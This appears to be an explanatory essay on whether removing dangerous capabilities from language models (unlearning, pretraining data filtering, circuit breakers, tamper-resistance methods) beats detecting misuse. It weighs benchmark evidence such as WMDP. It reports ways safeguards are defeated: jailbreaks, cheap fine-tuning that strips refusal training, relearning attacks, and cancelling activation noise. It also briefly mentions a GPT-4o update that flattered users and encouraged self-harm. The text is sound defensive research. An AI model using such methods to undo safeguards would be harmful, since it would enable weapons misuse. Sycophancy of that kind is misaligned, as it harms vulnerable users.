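# Is disabling a dangerous AI capability easier than detecting its misuse?

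## The two defences and what "easier" can mean

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it, which lets it answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights that let a model explain how a vaccine works may also let it help someone who wants to spread a disease. Developers therefore have to plan for misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to help cause serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. Much of the knowledge that could be misused this way is dual-use, meaning that it also has legitimate uses.

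The ordinary safeguard is refusal training. After the main training, the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) until it declines harmful requests. This changes what the model does with its knowledge but doesn't remove the knowledge. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledges that such training alters only surface behaviour and that a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo it. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the GPT-4 era, cites a study that reversed the safety training of several of Meta's downloadable Llama models for under $200. Clever prompting can also get a refusing model to answer without any change to its weights.

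Developers who want something stronger have two broad choices. Disabling, or capability removal, means changing the model or its training so that the model cannot do the harmful task. Detection means leaving the capability in place and spotting harmful requests or answers, either while the model runs or afterwards, so that developers can block them or take other action.

As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants a model to help with every programming language except COBOL, an old language still common in banking. To disable COBOL, the developer could remove COBOL manuals and programs from the training text (data filtering) or train the finished model to lose what it knows of the language (unlearning). Either way, a user who asks for a COBOL payroll program should get something that does not run, however they phrase the request. With detection, the model can still write working COBOL,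 but a second, usually smaller model (a classifier) checks the request and the draft answer for COBOL and stops the reply. A still smaller classifier (a probe) could do the same by reading the main model's internal activity. The developer might also review the logs later and close the accounts of people who keep trying.

### Where the weights are

Which of these defences can work depends on who holds the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scale of access, from models nobody outside the company can use to models released with all their code and data. Four settings matter for misuse.

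| Setting | Refusal training | Disabling | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model: users reach it only through the developer's servers | In force, but prompting can get round it | In force | In force |
| Hosted model that customers may fine-tune | Often weaker after fine-tuning | In force at first; fine-tuning may bring the capability back | In force, and can cover the customer's training examples too |
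| Open-weight model: anyone can download, run and alter it | Cheap to strip out | In force until someone trains the capability back | Optional for whoever runs the model |
| Stolen weights | Cheap to strip out | In force only if the thief took the disabled version | Absent |

In the first setting the developer has every tool, including the ability to reverse a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had released and which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

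Customer fine-tuning is a mixed case because the weights stay on the developer's servers, but an outsider influences what they contain. It can weaken safeguards even when the customer means no harm. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) starts from the known problem that a model trained further on ordinary specialist data often refuses far fewer harmful requests than before. The Frontier Model Forum lists screening customers, running classifiers over their training examples, and testing the model before and after fine-tuning as measures developers can take. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, suggest that the provider could apply unlearning to the customised model before putting it into service. Classifiers that read only text still work because they don't depend on the weights. Probes are less dependable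 because they generally need retraining for each new version of a model, and a customised model is arguably a new version.

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer detect misuse in the usual sense. A developer can publish filters alongside the model, and Casper and colleagues think this is worth doing, but users can trivially switch them off. Nobody can monitor all the copies or recall them. Only the safeguards built into the weights stay in every copy, and enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo those too, so the realistic aim is to make retraining laborious. One person's retraining can also save others the work, since they can download the retrained model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

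Theft produces much the same situation. A developer that relies on detection keeps a fully capable model on its servers, where a thief could steal it. Disabling the capability in the public version doesn't remove this risk if the developer also keeps the unrestricted original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it also says current security may not stop the most capable attackers.

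Asking whether disabling is easier than detection therefore makes sense only for hosted models. For open or stolen weights, detection is unavailable, so the remaining question is whether disabling works well enough to be worth doing. That question is pressing because, according to the same report, the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### Three meanings of "easier"

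People who call one defence easier than the other may have any of three things in mind.

"Easier" may mean that a defence takes fewer resources to build and run. Disabling a capability takes computing and expert time once per model, because experts must decide what to remove. Detecting misuse adds a little computing and delay to every exchange for as long as the service runs, and somebody has to review the flagged exchanges.

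People who call one defence easier than another may mean that it is harder to defeat. A filter that blocks any message containing the word "COBOL" takes an afternoon to write, but a user can get around it by not using the word. This sense matters most for misuse, because the people to worry about will keep trying after the first failure.

Or they may mean that it takes less away from legitimate users. Every safeguard removes some harmless ability or service, and this is its collateral loss. Blocking all discussion of pre-1990 business software would make the COBOL ban very hard to get around, but it would also shut out computing historians and most of the people who maintain old bank systems.

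A defence can be easier in one of the three senses but much harder in another. Most disagreements over the title question are clearer once we know which sense each speaker means.

### What researchers measure

The basic measures of disabling use two sets of examples. The forget set covers abilities the model should lose, and the retain set covers abilities it should keep. A good result is low accuracy on the forget set and unchanged accuracy on the retain set.

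In a stricter version of this idea, *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) would reserve the word "unlearning" for a procedure that makes a trained model exactly or approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on all the same data except the forget set, the part to be unlearned. For the COBOL ban, the comparison would be with a model that had never read any COBOL. Such a model might still make a fair guess at a simple COBOL program from its knowledge of other languages, so the right score on the forget set is not necessarily zero.

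Safety researchers mostly use the terms more loosely. They want to remove a whole subject from a model, but nobody can list every document that taught the model about it, so the forget set is only a sample of material on the subject. In Li and colleagues' biology experiments, the forget set was a collection of research papers and the retain set was text from Wikipedia. Safety researchers also seldom have a model trained without the subject to compare against.

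Neither accuracy figure shows how hard the capability is to restore. Recovery cost measures this by the examples, training steps or money needed to bring it back. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists resistance to relearning among the things to assess, along with resistance to attack, the computing a method needs, its side effects, and whether the forgetting still holds when a question is reworded. The paper warns that simple scores are unsuitable when safety depends on the result, because there are many ways to draw knowledge out of a model and any one test covers few of them.

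Detection has two basic error rates, the share of harmful exchanges it misses and the share of harmless exchanges it wrongly blocks. Making a classifier stricter lowers the first and raises the second. Because harmful exchanges are rare, even a low rate of wrongful blocking can mean that most blocked exchanges are harmless. For example, if one exchange in 100,000 were harmful and a classifier wrongly blocked one harmless exchange in 1,000, it would block about a hundred harmless exchanges for each harmful one it received.

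These measures have no common unit, so a thousand steps of fine-tuning can't be converted into a two per cent miss rate. The best shared measure is probably the attacker's effort, in hours, money and skill, but even that comparison is rough because the attacks yield different things. An attacker who gets past a classifier may get a single answer, and the developer may notice and close the gap, whereas restoring a capability in downloaded weights yields a model that will keep answering indefinitely.

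### WMDP, MMLU and the meaning of a low score

Much of the published evidence on disabling rests on two multiple-choice tests. Li and colleagues built the first, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), at a cost of more than $200,000. Its questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and each offers four answers, so blind guessing scores 25 per cent. To avoid publishing hazardous knowledge, the experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that precedes it, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. The original paper reports 4,157 questions. Later work uses 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) still uses the test to measure hazardous capability.

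The second test checks what the model has kept. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, many of them from practice papers for real examinations. Researchers typically report both tests together. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, its biology score on WMDP fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. The MMLU average hid steep drops on the virology and computer security questions.

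Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low WMDP score "likely" lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. They trained probes on the internal activity of the altered models, and the probes recovered the right answers only slightly more often than chance. Models also scored about the same on the public questions as on 122 biology questions judged too sensitive to publish, both before and after unlearning. WMDP scores therefore do seem to reflect knowledge relevant to misuse.

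A low score on WMDP is still weak evidence that a model has lost a capability. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's internal activity as it runs, without changing its weights. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.10 to 26.47 per cent, close to random guessing, while the model's MMLU score fell by less than a point. The knowledge was still in the weights, and anyone who held them could run the model without the redirection. Yoon and colleagues therefore classify WMDP as a measure of suppression, and they point to studies in which a little extra training, or just compressing the model, brought back information that had seemed forgotten.

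The multiple-choice format also makes scores hard to interpret. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions, and it set aside 405 of the 1,273 because other models could guess the answer without seeing the question. A model that knew no biology but was otherwise competent might therefore score well above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, and one that scores exactly 25 may be confused rather than ignorant. The paper also reports results from a harder version that hides the options and scores each possible answer separately. Models that had never read the relevant biology did slightly worse on this version than models whose knowledge had been suppressed by later training, but they did better in multiple choice.

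The questions also don't correspond closely to the dangerous knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of 128 cybersecurity questions checked by hand did not test anything dangerous. For a model that began at 58 per cent, the paper estimates that removing only the dangerous knowledge should leave a score of about 30, so a fall to 25 would suggest that harmless knowledge was lost as well. *SHRED* (2026) finds that fewer than half of the correct cybersecurity answers share even one distinctive word with the forget texts supplied alongside the questions, and that many of the matches are coincidence. A method could erase exactly what the forget set contains and still leave a good part of the test answerable, so a method that lowers the score to chance has probably removed or hidden a good deal more.

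## The case for removing a capability after training

If a developer removes dangerous knowledge from a model, nobody has to judge which requests are safe to answer or which users to trust. Refusal training and detection both leave the knowledge in the model, so they work only if the model or a monitor judges each request correctly, and a determined user can keep rewording a request until that judgment fails. Judging the user is no easier, because a developer can seldom tell whether an account belongs to a student or a professional hacker.

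Li and colleagues argue that an unlearned model lacks the knowledge a malicious user needs, even after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards). Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) add in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that developers who train a model to resist attacks have to anticipate those attacks, and people keep inventing new ones, whereas disabling harmful outputs only requires describing the outputs, whatever prompts might lead to them.

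Removal also persists in released or stolen copies of the disabled model, where the developer can't detect misuse. Altered copies of released models are already causing harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The developer can act against people who alter models in this way only before release.

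The argument applies best to knowledge that is specific and hard to work out from first principles, such as the details of a laboratory protocol. Many skills depend on such knowledge. For example, nobody can write COBOL without knowing its syntax. The argument is weaker for general abilities, such as reasoning through a long plan, which a model needs for almost everything. Li and colleagues made a similar distinction when they wrote WMDP questions on chemistry but didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge from models, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

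### RMU: moving activations to a random target

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and each of its layers revises the list before passing it on. Researchers call these lists activations, or representations. The later layers compute the answer from the earlier layers' activations, so a developer can ruin an answer by changing those activations.

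Li and colleagues' method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), does this by fine-tuning. The developer picks one layer and draws a random direction **u**, a list of numbers whose overall length is 1. This direction stays the same throughout training. Multiplying it by a constant c gives a target far from where activations normally lie. For every token in the forget set, training penalises the squared distance between the model's activation **h** at that layer and the target:

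L_forget = average of ‖**h** − c**u**‖² over tokens in the forget set

For tokens in the retain set, training penalises any departure from **h**₀, the activation that an untouched copy of the model produces for the same token:

L_retain = average of ‖**h** − **h**₀‖² over tokens in the retain set

The full loss is L_forget + α·L_retain, where α sets how strongly training preserves the model's behavior on harmless text. Training updates only the weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it, which keeps the compute low enough for large models.

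To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose each activation has only two numbers, **u** is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). If a token in a virology paper has the activation (1, −2), its forget loss is (1 − 6)² + (−2 − 8)² = 25 + 100 = 125. A step that covers a fifth of the distance to the target moves the activation to (2, 0) and cuts the loss to 16 + 64 = 80. Suppose the same weight change also shifts a token in a Wikipedia article from (3, 1) to (3.1, 0.8). The retain loss rises from 0 to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, which adds 5 to the total when α is 100. The step still lowers the total loss by 40, because the forget loss falls by 45. A step that moved the Wikipedia token by one unit would add 100 to the total, and training would avoid it.

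By the end of training, the virology token's activation is close to (6, 8), and its length has grown from 2.2 to about 10. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that this length makes the activation hard for later layers to process, and the model responds to hazardous questions with gibberish.

The original results were strong by the standards of 2024. On Yi-34B, an open-weight model with 34 billion parameters, RMU lowered the WMDP biology score from 75.3 to 30.7 per cent and the cybersecurity score from 49.7 to 29.0, while MMLU fell only from 72.6 to 70.6. The best of three earlier unlearning methods left the smaller Zephyr-7B with 43.8 per cent on biology, lowered its MMLU score by about seven points and almost destroyed its ability to hold a conversation. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for jailbreaks, which got the original Yi-34B to answer in fewer than 50 steps. The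 unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. They tried only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, so this is an example rather than a measure of how often RMU resists such attacks.

RMU also depends on choices that are hard to get right in advance. Li and colleagues prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because text too close to the forget set retaught the model what it was supposed to forget. The constant c also needs tuning. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant, Adaptive RMU, that sets the length of the target in proportion to the length of the original activation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for disturbing all features of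 an activation alike, even though hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap in the activation, and proposes disturbing features selectively.

### Circuit breakers: moving activations anywhere else

Zou and colleagues extended the idea from hazardous knowledge to harmful answers in general. They named their technique after the circuit breaker because it interrupts the model when its internal activity starts heading towards a harmful answer. This is rerouting, and its loss doesn't need a target. It compares the activation **h** that the model now produces on harmful text with the activation **h**₀ that the original model produced:

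L_reroute = max(0, cos(**h**, **h**₀))

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The virology token's original activation was (1, −2). At the start of training, the old and new activations are identical, so the loss is 1. If training turns the activation to (4, 2), the two are at right angles and the loss is 0. Turning it further, to (−1, 2), leaves the loss at 0 because the formula counts negative values as 0. RMU pushes the activation towards a specific target, while rerouting only requires it to stop resembling the original. When Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss on their own task, training did not converge.

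A retain loss much like RMU's keeps the model's activations on harmless text close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and gradually shifts it toward retention until the two are weighted equally. A model that already refuses harmful requests won't show much of the internal activity behind harmful output when it reads one, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone.

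They tested two small open-weight models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with plain requests and with nine kinds of attack that were not used in training. Some of the attacks required access to the model's internals. Mistral-7B's average rate of compliance fell from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent. Scores on general tests fell by less than 1 per cent. The most successful attack still got harmful answers from the protected Mistral model 23.3 per cent of the time. A version of the method for AI agents, which act through software tools, reduced compliance with harmful requests by more than 80 per cent, even when the test forced the model to begin a tool call.

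When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on a single category of harm, protection in other categories depended on how similar those categories were to the training examples. Training on a narrow category such as cybercrime protected other categories less than training on a broad one. A developer therefore needs good examples of every kind of output it wants to prevent, even if it may not need to foresee every attack.

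Zou and colleagues also compared disabling with detection directly. They used the same examples to train probes that stopped an answer when they detected harmful activity in the model, and set the thresholds so that the probes wrongly refused about as many ordinary requests as the rerouted model did. Averaged over plain requests and four attacks, the better of two probes let through 14.3 per cent of harmful requests on Mistral, compared with 11.2 per cent for rerouting. On Llama the figures were 6.8 and 3.1 per cent. These modest differences may understate rerouting's advantage, because the attackers in this test didn't know about the probes or try to fool them.

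### RepNoise and TAR: planning for an attacker who can retrain

The losses used in RMU and circuit breakers have no term for what happens when somebody trains the model further. Two other methods from 2024 tried to add one.

*Representation Noising* (2024) argues that a model is fundamentally unsafe if an attacker can retrain it for harm, however sophisticated its guardrails are. Its method, RepNoise, pushes the activations for harmful text towards random directions to reduce the mutual information between the activations and the text, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. If the activations were pure noise, they would reveal nothing about the text that produced them, and an attacker's fine-tuning would have little to build on. RMU concentrates on one layer, whereas RepNoise works layer by layer to cover the whole depth of the model, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning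 Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field.

The original paper presents RepNoise as a defence against attackers whose data resembles the developer's own harmful examples. Even against these attackers it has limits, and the survey suggests that defences of this type tend to weaken as the proportion of harmful examples in the attacker's data rises.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put the attack inside the training procedure. Their method, TAR, runs a loop. It takes a copy of the current model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful material as an attacker would, and measures how far the attack succeeded. It then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would succeed less, while a retain term protects ordinary abilities. The loop repeats many times. In outline, training looks for weights θ that minimise

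average over simulated attacks A of L_harm(A(θ)) + λ·L_retain(θ)

where A(θ) stands for the weights after the attack, L_harm is large when the attacked model has regained the harmful skill, and λ sets the importance of the retain term.

Suppose two models both fail to write COBOL today, but a hundred steps of training would restore the skill in only one of them. A loss based only on current answers would be the same for both. TAR's loss is lower for the model that would still fail after the training, and measuring this difference requires the extra computing.

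Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, whereas a few steps could then remove refusal training and ordinary unlearning. This was an advance, although hundreds of steps is still a small amount of training. The approach also has a built-in weakness because the developer chooses which attacks to simulate, and a real attacker can choose others. Casper and colleagues note that TAR and similar methods each train against only a narrow class of tampering, and suggest training against a more varied set of attacks.

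### Removing, scrambling and hiding

These methods are all called unlearning or something similar, but they may affect the knowledge in quite different ways. A method *removes* a capability if the weights no longer contain the information behind it, so that restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. A method *scrambles* a capability if much of the information remains but produces activity too garbled for the rest of the model to use. A method *hides* a capability if the information and the means of using it are intact, but a small addition keeps it out of the answers. Refusal training is the clearest example of hiding. The survey cites evidence that fine-tuning in general often puts a thin "wrapper" around a capability and leaves the capability itself unchanged.

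A low WMDP score is compatible with all of these outcomes, but the strong argument for disabling a capability requires removing it, or at least scrambling it irreversibly.

A loss on activations doesn't guarantee either. Suppose two virology tokens carry two different facts, and their activations are (1, −2) and (1.5, −1). With RMU's target at (6, 8), their losses are 125 and 101.25. The model could learn to recognise virology and add the same shift, (4.9, 9.9), to each activation. The activations would become (5.9, 7.9) and (6.4, 8.9), and the losses would fall to 0.02 and 0.97, both reductions of more than 99 per cent. But the difference between the two activations would still be (0.5, 1), so everything that distinguished the two facts would survive. Moving both tokens to the same point would erase the difference at this layer, but it would take much finer adjustments for very little further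 reduction in the loss, and it wouldn't change the weights of the earlier layers.

Something like this does seem to happen. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, examined the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU. It found that hazardous text floods the model's internal activity with "junk", which causes most of the incoherence in its output. Cancelling the junk made the model's writing coherent again and restored about 71 per cent of its lost performance on the biology questions and 45 per cent on the cybersecurity questions. RMU therefore scrambled or hid much of the knowledge it appeared to remove, though it may also have done some deeper damage to that knowledge.

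*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces RMU's random target with a direction that corresponds to truthfulness inside the model. The resulting models do about as well on the unlearning tests and give more truthful answers on an unrelated benchmark. This suggests that RMU's loss moves activations to a new place rather than deleting what they contain, since a useful target works about as well as a random one.

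*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct test of removal, which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger introduced in 2024. Researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts that are as independent of one another as possible, retrain it on 80 per cent of them, and ask about the remaining 20 per cent. Retraining on the first group shouldn't teach the model the second, so a model that has lost the information should still fail on those questions. If its accuracy on them rises, the information was probably still in the weights. After unlearning with plain RMU, most of the lost accuracy comes back.

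The test may be too strict as a measure of whether knowledge was deleted. After some methods, a model that recovers the facts quickly may have rebuilt them with the help of related knowledge rather than kept them. This distinction matters little to a developer trying to prevent misuse, because an attacker can recover the facts just as quickly either way.

On a hosted model, hiding a capability well may be as good as removing it, because users can't undo the scrambling of the model's internal activations, or retrain the model unless the developer offers fine-tuning. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for that setting. Circuit breakers can also sharply reduce harmful answers under many prompts, though no one has established that the knowledge has left the weights. Hiding isn't enough for open-weight models, and Casper and colleagues think methods applied after training may face fundamental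 limits in how deeply they can remove some kinds of knowledge.

They also describe avoiding the problem by teaching the model false beliefs about hazardous procedures instead of trying to make it ignorant. So far the false beliefs don't generalise reliably, and editing one belief can disturb others. More careful targeting may also help. Guo et al. (2024), in *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, found that unlearning was more robust to changes of format and to relearning when they confined it to the components that the model uses to recall facts. Automated methods of finding the components led to smaller edits but much less robust results.

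### What the newer methods add

In 2025 and 2026, researchers have mostly accepted that earlier methods too often hide a capability instead of removing it, and have looked for changes that are harder to reverse. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran hundreds of small experiments for *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*. Almost every method they tried made the model perform badly on the forget set, but relearning usually restored its performance at once.

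Sondej and colleagues offer a hypothesis, which they didn't test directly, for why simulated attacks help. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights that contribute to the model's current output. Ordinary unlearning may only make a harmful circuit dormant, and once the circuit contributes nothing to the output, training can no longer erase it. A simulated attack reactivates the circuit so that training can continue to work on it.

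MUDMAN keeps TAR's simulated attacker and adds two things. The more important is disruption masking, which changes a weight only when the same direction of change would help the model forget and help it on the retain set. If lowering a weight would help forgetting but harm performance on ordinary text, the weight stays as it is. Earlier methods made such changes too and relied on the retain loss to repair the harm. MUDMAN also rescales each unlearning step to a constant size, because the steps otherwise shrink as training goes on.

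Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40 per cent. However, they used a simplified version of TAR without its opening stage, which disturbs the activations much as RepNoise does. Their largest model had about one billion parameters and scored only 43.5 per cent on the biology questions without any unlearning, so it had little dangerous knowledge to remove.

Xiao and colleagues explain the ease of relearning by the geometry of activations. Although an activation contains thousands of numbers, most of the variation between texts lies along a few dominant directions that many texts share. Existing methods mainly change the model along these directions, and relearning quickly reverses the change. In a simplified mathematical model, the fraction of the change that an attacker recovers along a given direction after T steps is roughly

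1 − exp(−kσ²T)

where σ² is the amount of variation along that direction and k is a constant. If kσ²T equals 3 for a dominant direction, the attacker has recovered 95 per cent of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variation, the attacker has recovered about 3 per cent after the same number of steps.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning, therefore removes the dominant directions before calculating the loss, so that the changes fall mainly on the minor ones. It can be added to RMU or to other methods. The best combination for biology lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 64.0 to 22.8 per cent, and relearning raised it to only 26.4, with an MMLU loss of less than a point. With plain RMU, the score climbed back to 49.8 per cent in the same test. Of the results for methods applied after training, this comes closest to true removal. Xiao and colleagues caution that they focused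 on relearning, and that the method may need additional defences against jailbreaks or against the recovery of knowledge when someone compresses the model.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) targets the learning process. Fine-tuning calculates a gradient, which indicates how a small change in each weight would improve the answers, and then adjusts the weights accordingly. A method can suppress harmful answers without shrinking these gradients. To demonstrate this, the team applied several unlearning methods, as a precaution, to a model that had never learned a set of facts about invented authors, and then taught it the facts. The model learned a substantial part of them under every method.

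Gradient sealing is meant to make the relevant gradients small. Many units in a language model pass their signal through a gate. When a gate's input is strongly negative, changing it barely affects the output, so almost no gradient gets through. The method first trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material to find which gates open as the copy learns. Starting again from the original weights, it then pushes the inputs of those gates below a negative threshold τ, with a penalty of max(0, z − τ)² for an input z. With τ at −4, an input of −1 incurs a penalty of 9, and an input of −5 incurs none. Other terms in the loss suppress harmful answers and protect ordinary ones, as in earlier methods.

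After a fine-tuning attack on Zephyr-7B, the sealed model scored 34.1 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 65.4 per cent with no defence. RMU, a method two years older, scored 34.8 per cent under the same attack, so sealing improved on it by less than a point. RMU scored much higher, 49.8 per cent, when Xiao and colleagues tested it on a different model with a different attack, which suggests that these scores depend as much on the strength of the attack as on the quality of the defence.

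The tests on invented authors included the study's largest model, which has nine billion parameters. When the attacker trained on the same examples the developer had used to build the defence, sealing cut the attacker's score at the fifth round of training from 90.9 to 45.1 per cent. But the sealed model scored 92.9 per cent when the attacker used different examples about the same authors, a slightly worse result for the developer than having no defence.

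## The case for never letting the model learn it

Retraining can undo most of the methods described so far, so some researchers conclude that it is too late to remove a capability once the model has learned it. If a model never learns the material, its weights contain no hidden knowledge to recover, and an attacker has to teach it the subject from the beginning.

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, so the simplest way to keep a subject out is to filter the text before this stage starts. But the developer has to find the relevant documents among hundreds of millions of others, and can't measure the effect properly without training a model on the remaining text.

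### Deep Ignorance: filtering biology out of the training text

O'Brien and colleagues released the most complete public test of filtering, *Deep Ignorance*, in August 2025. The team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit that builds open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the training text, so they could attribute differences between the models to the filter. The filter was meant to keep out the biology that WMDP tests.

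Their filter had to process more than 400 million documents without much computing, so it worked in two stages. The first stage searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a large language model had extracted from the biology papers in WMDP's forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, went straight into the training text. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents checked whether each remaining document was really about the unwanted topics. For the COBOL ban, the first stage would set aside any document with at least two COBOL terms, and the second would put back a history of computing that mentioned them only in passing. Even running both stages on all the text added only 0.83 per cent to the computing that training required.

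The word list is crude without the classifier. In a test that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98 per cent of the documents on the unwanted topics, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were on those topics. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their "strong" filter dropped everything the word list flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage with better text. Their "weak" filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it dropped only 5 per cent. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens of text in total.

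| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice (%) | WMDP biology, options hidden (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |

The multiple-choice column leaves out the 405 questions that the team set aside as guessable. The filtered models do little better than chance without the options, but still beat it by nine or ten points when given them, perhaps by using clues in the wording or general biology. The weak filter barely lowered MMLU scores, and the strong one lowered them by less than two points.

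These models were weak even for their size. The team trained them only until the unfiltered version got about half of the WMDP biology questions right, then used its remaining computing power for filtering experiments. It also left out the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### How the filtered models stood up to attack

The fine-tuning results matter more for the argument than the initial scores. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on papers about the filtered topics for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed clearly below the unfiltered one. An unfiltered model protected by circuit breakers returned to its original level after a small fraction of that training. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid the circuit breakers, but it left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged. This matters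 for open-weight models, whose users could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

By the team's count, earlier defences had resisted at most a few hundred steps, so this was more than a tenfold improvement. The team didn't test TAR because they considered it too expensive and unreliable, and the experiments predate the 2026 unlearning methods, so the gap may now be smaller.

O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning "is not a very large amount". Anyone who can run a hundred steps probably has the equipment and skill to run several thousand more, and the attacks in the study took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The researchers expect good training material to be harder to get than computing. They used papers that experts had already selected for WMDP at considerable cost, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than this relatively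 harmless stand-in. But nobody knows how much material, or of what quality, an attacker would need. According to EleutherAI's own summary of the work, the researchers hope that filtering will hold back people who are short of data, but they don't expect it to survive unlimited fine-tuning on good text. In 2026, researchers challenged even this degree of durability.

Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. Without it, the filtered models scored close to chance. With it, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model, because they could read facts they had never learned, and pretraining can't leave out the ability to read.

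Adding circuit breakers made filtered models do badly even when the abstract contained the answer, because circuit breakers respond to what the model's internal activity is about, wherever the information came from. The combination also resisted some attacks better than either defence alone, including prompts that contained a series of worked examples. However, every version failed when an attacker fine-tuned the model and also put the information in the prompt. The added protection is therefore useful on a hosted model but much less so on an open-weight one.

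The team also tried adding papers containing deliberately false biology to the final stage of training. They found no convincing evidence that this worked better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores, possibly because the models still learned the vocabulary from the false papers.

Filtering also seems to suit some targets better than others. Other researchers have filtered out toxic or generally "harmful" text and found that the resulting models sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because filtering can keep a model from learning about a weapon but can't make it unwilling to help. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents doesn't learn them. But a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a bad request, so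 there is no small set of documents to remove.

### Anthropic's filtering study

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its own experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training text. They also trained models in pairs, one on filtered documents and one on the same number of unfiltered documents.

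Their filter used a small language model, fine-tuned to recognise harmful content, to score every document without first screening by word list. The team dropped documents that scored above an adjustable threshold. They had compared six kinds of classifier on AI-written documents. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model given written instructions about what to flag, but it was too expensive to run on all the training text. When the team used it only to double-check what the small model had flagged, the trained model's harmful knowledge went slightly up instead of down. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones in the test. A filter that does well on a test set may therefore do badly in practice, and the developer may learn this only after paying for a training run.

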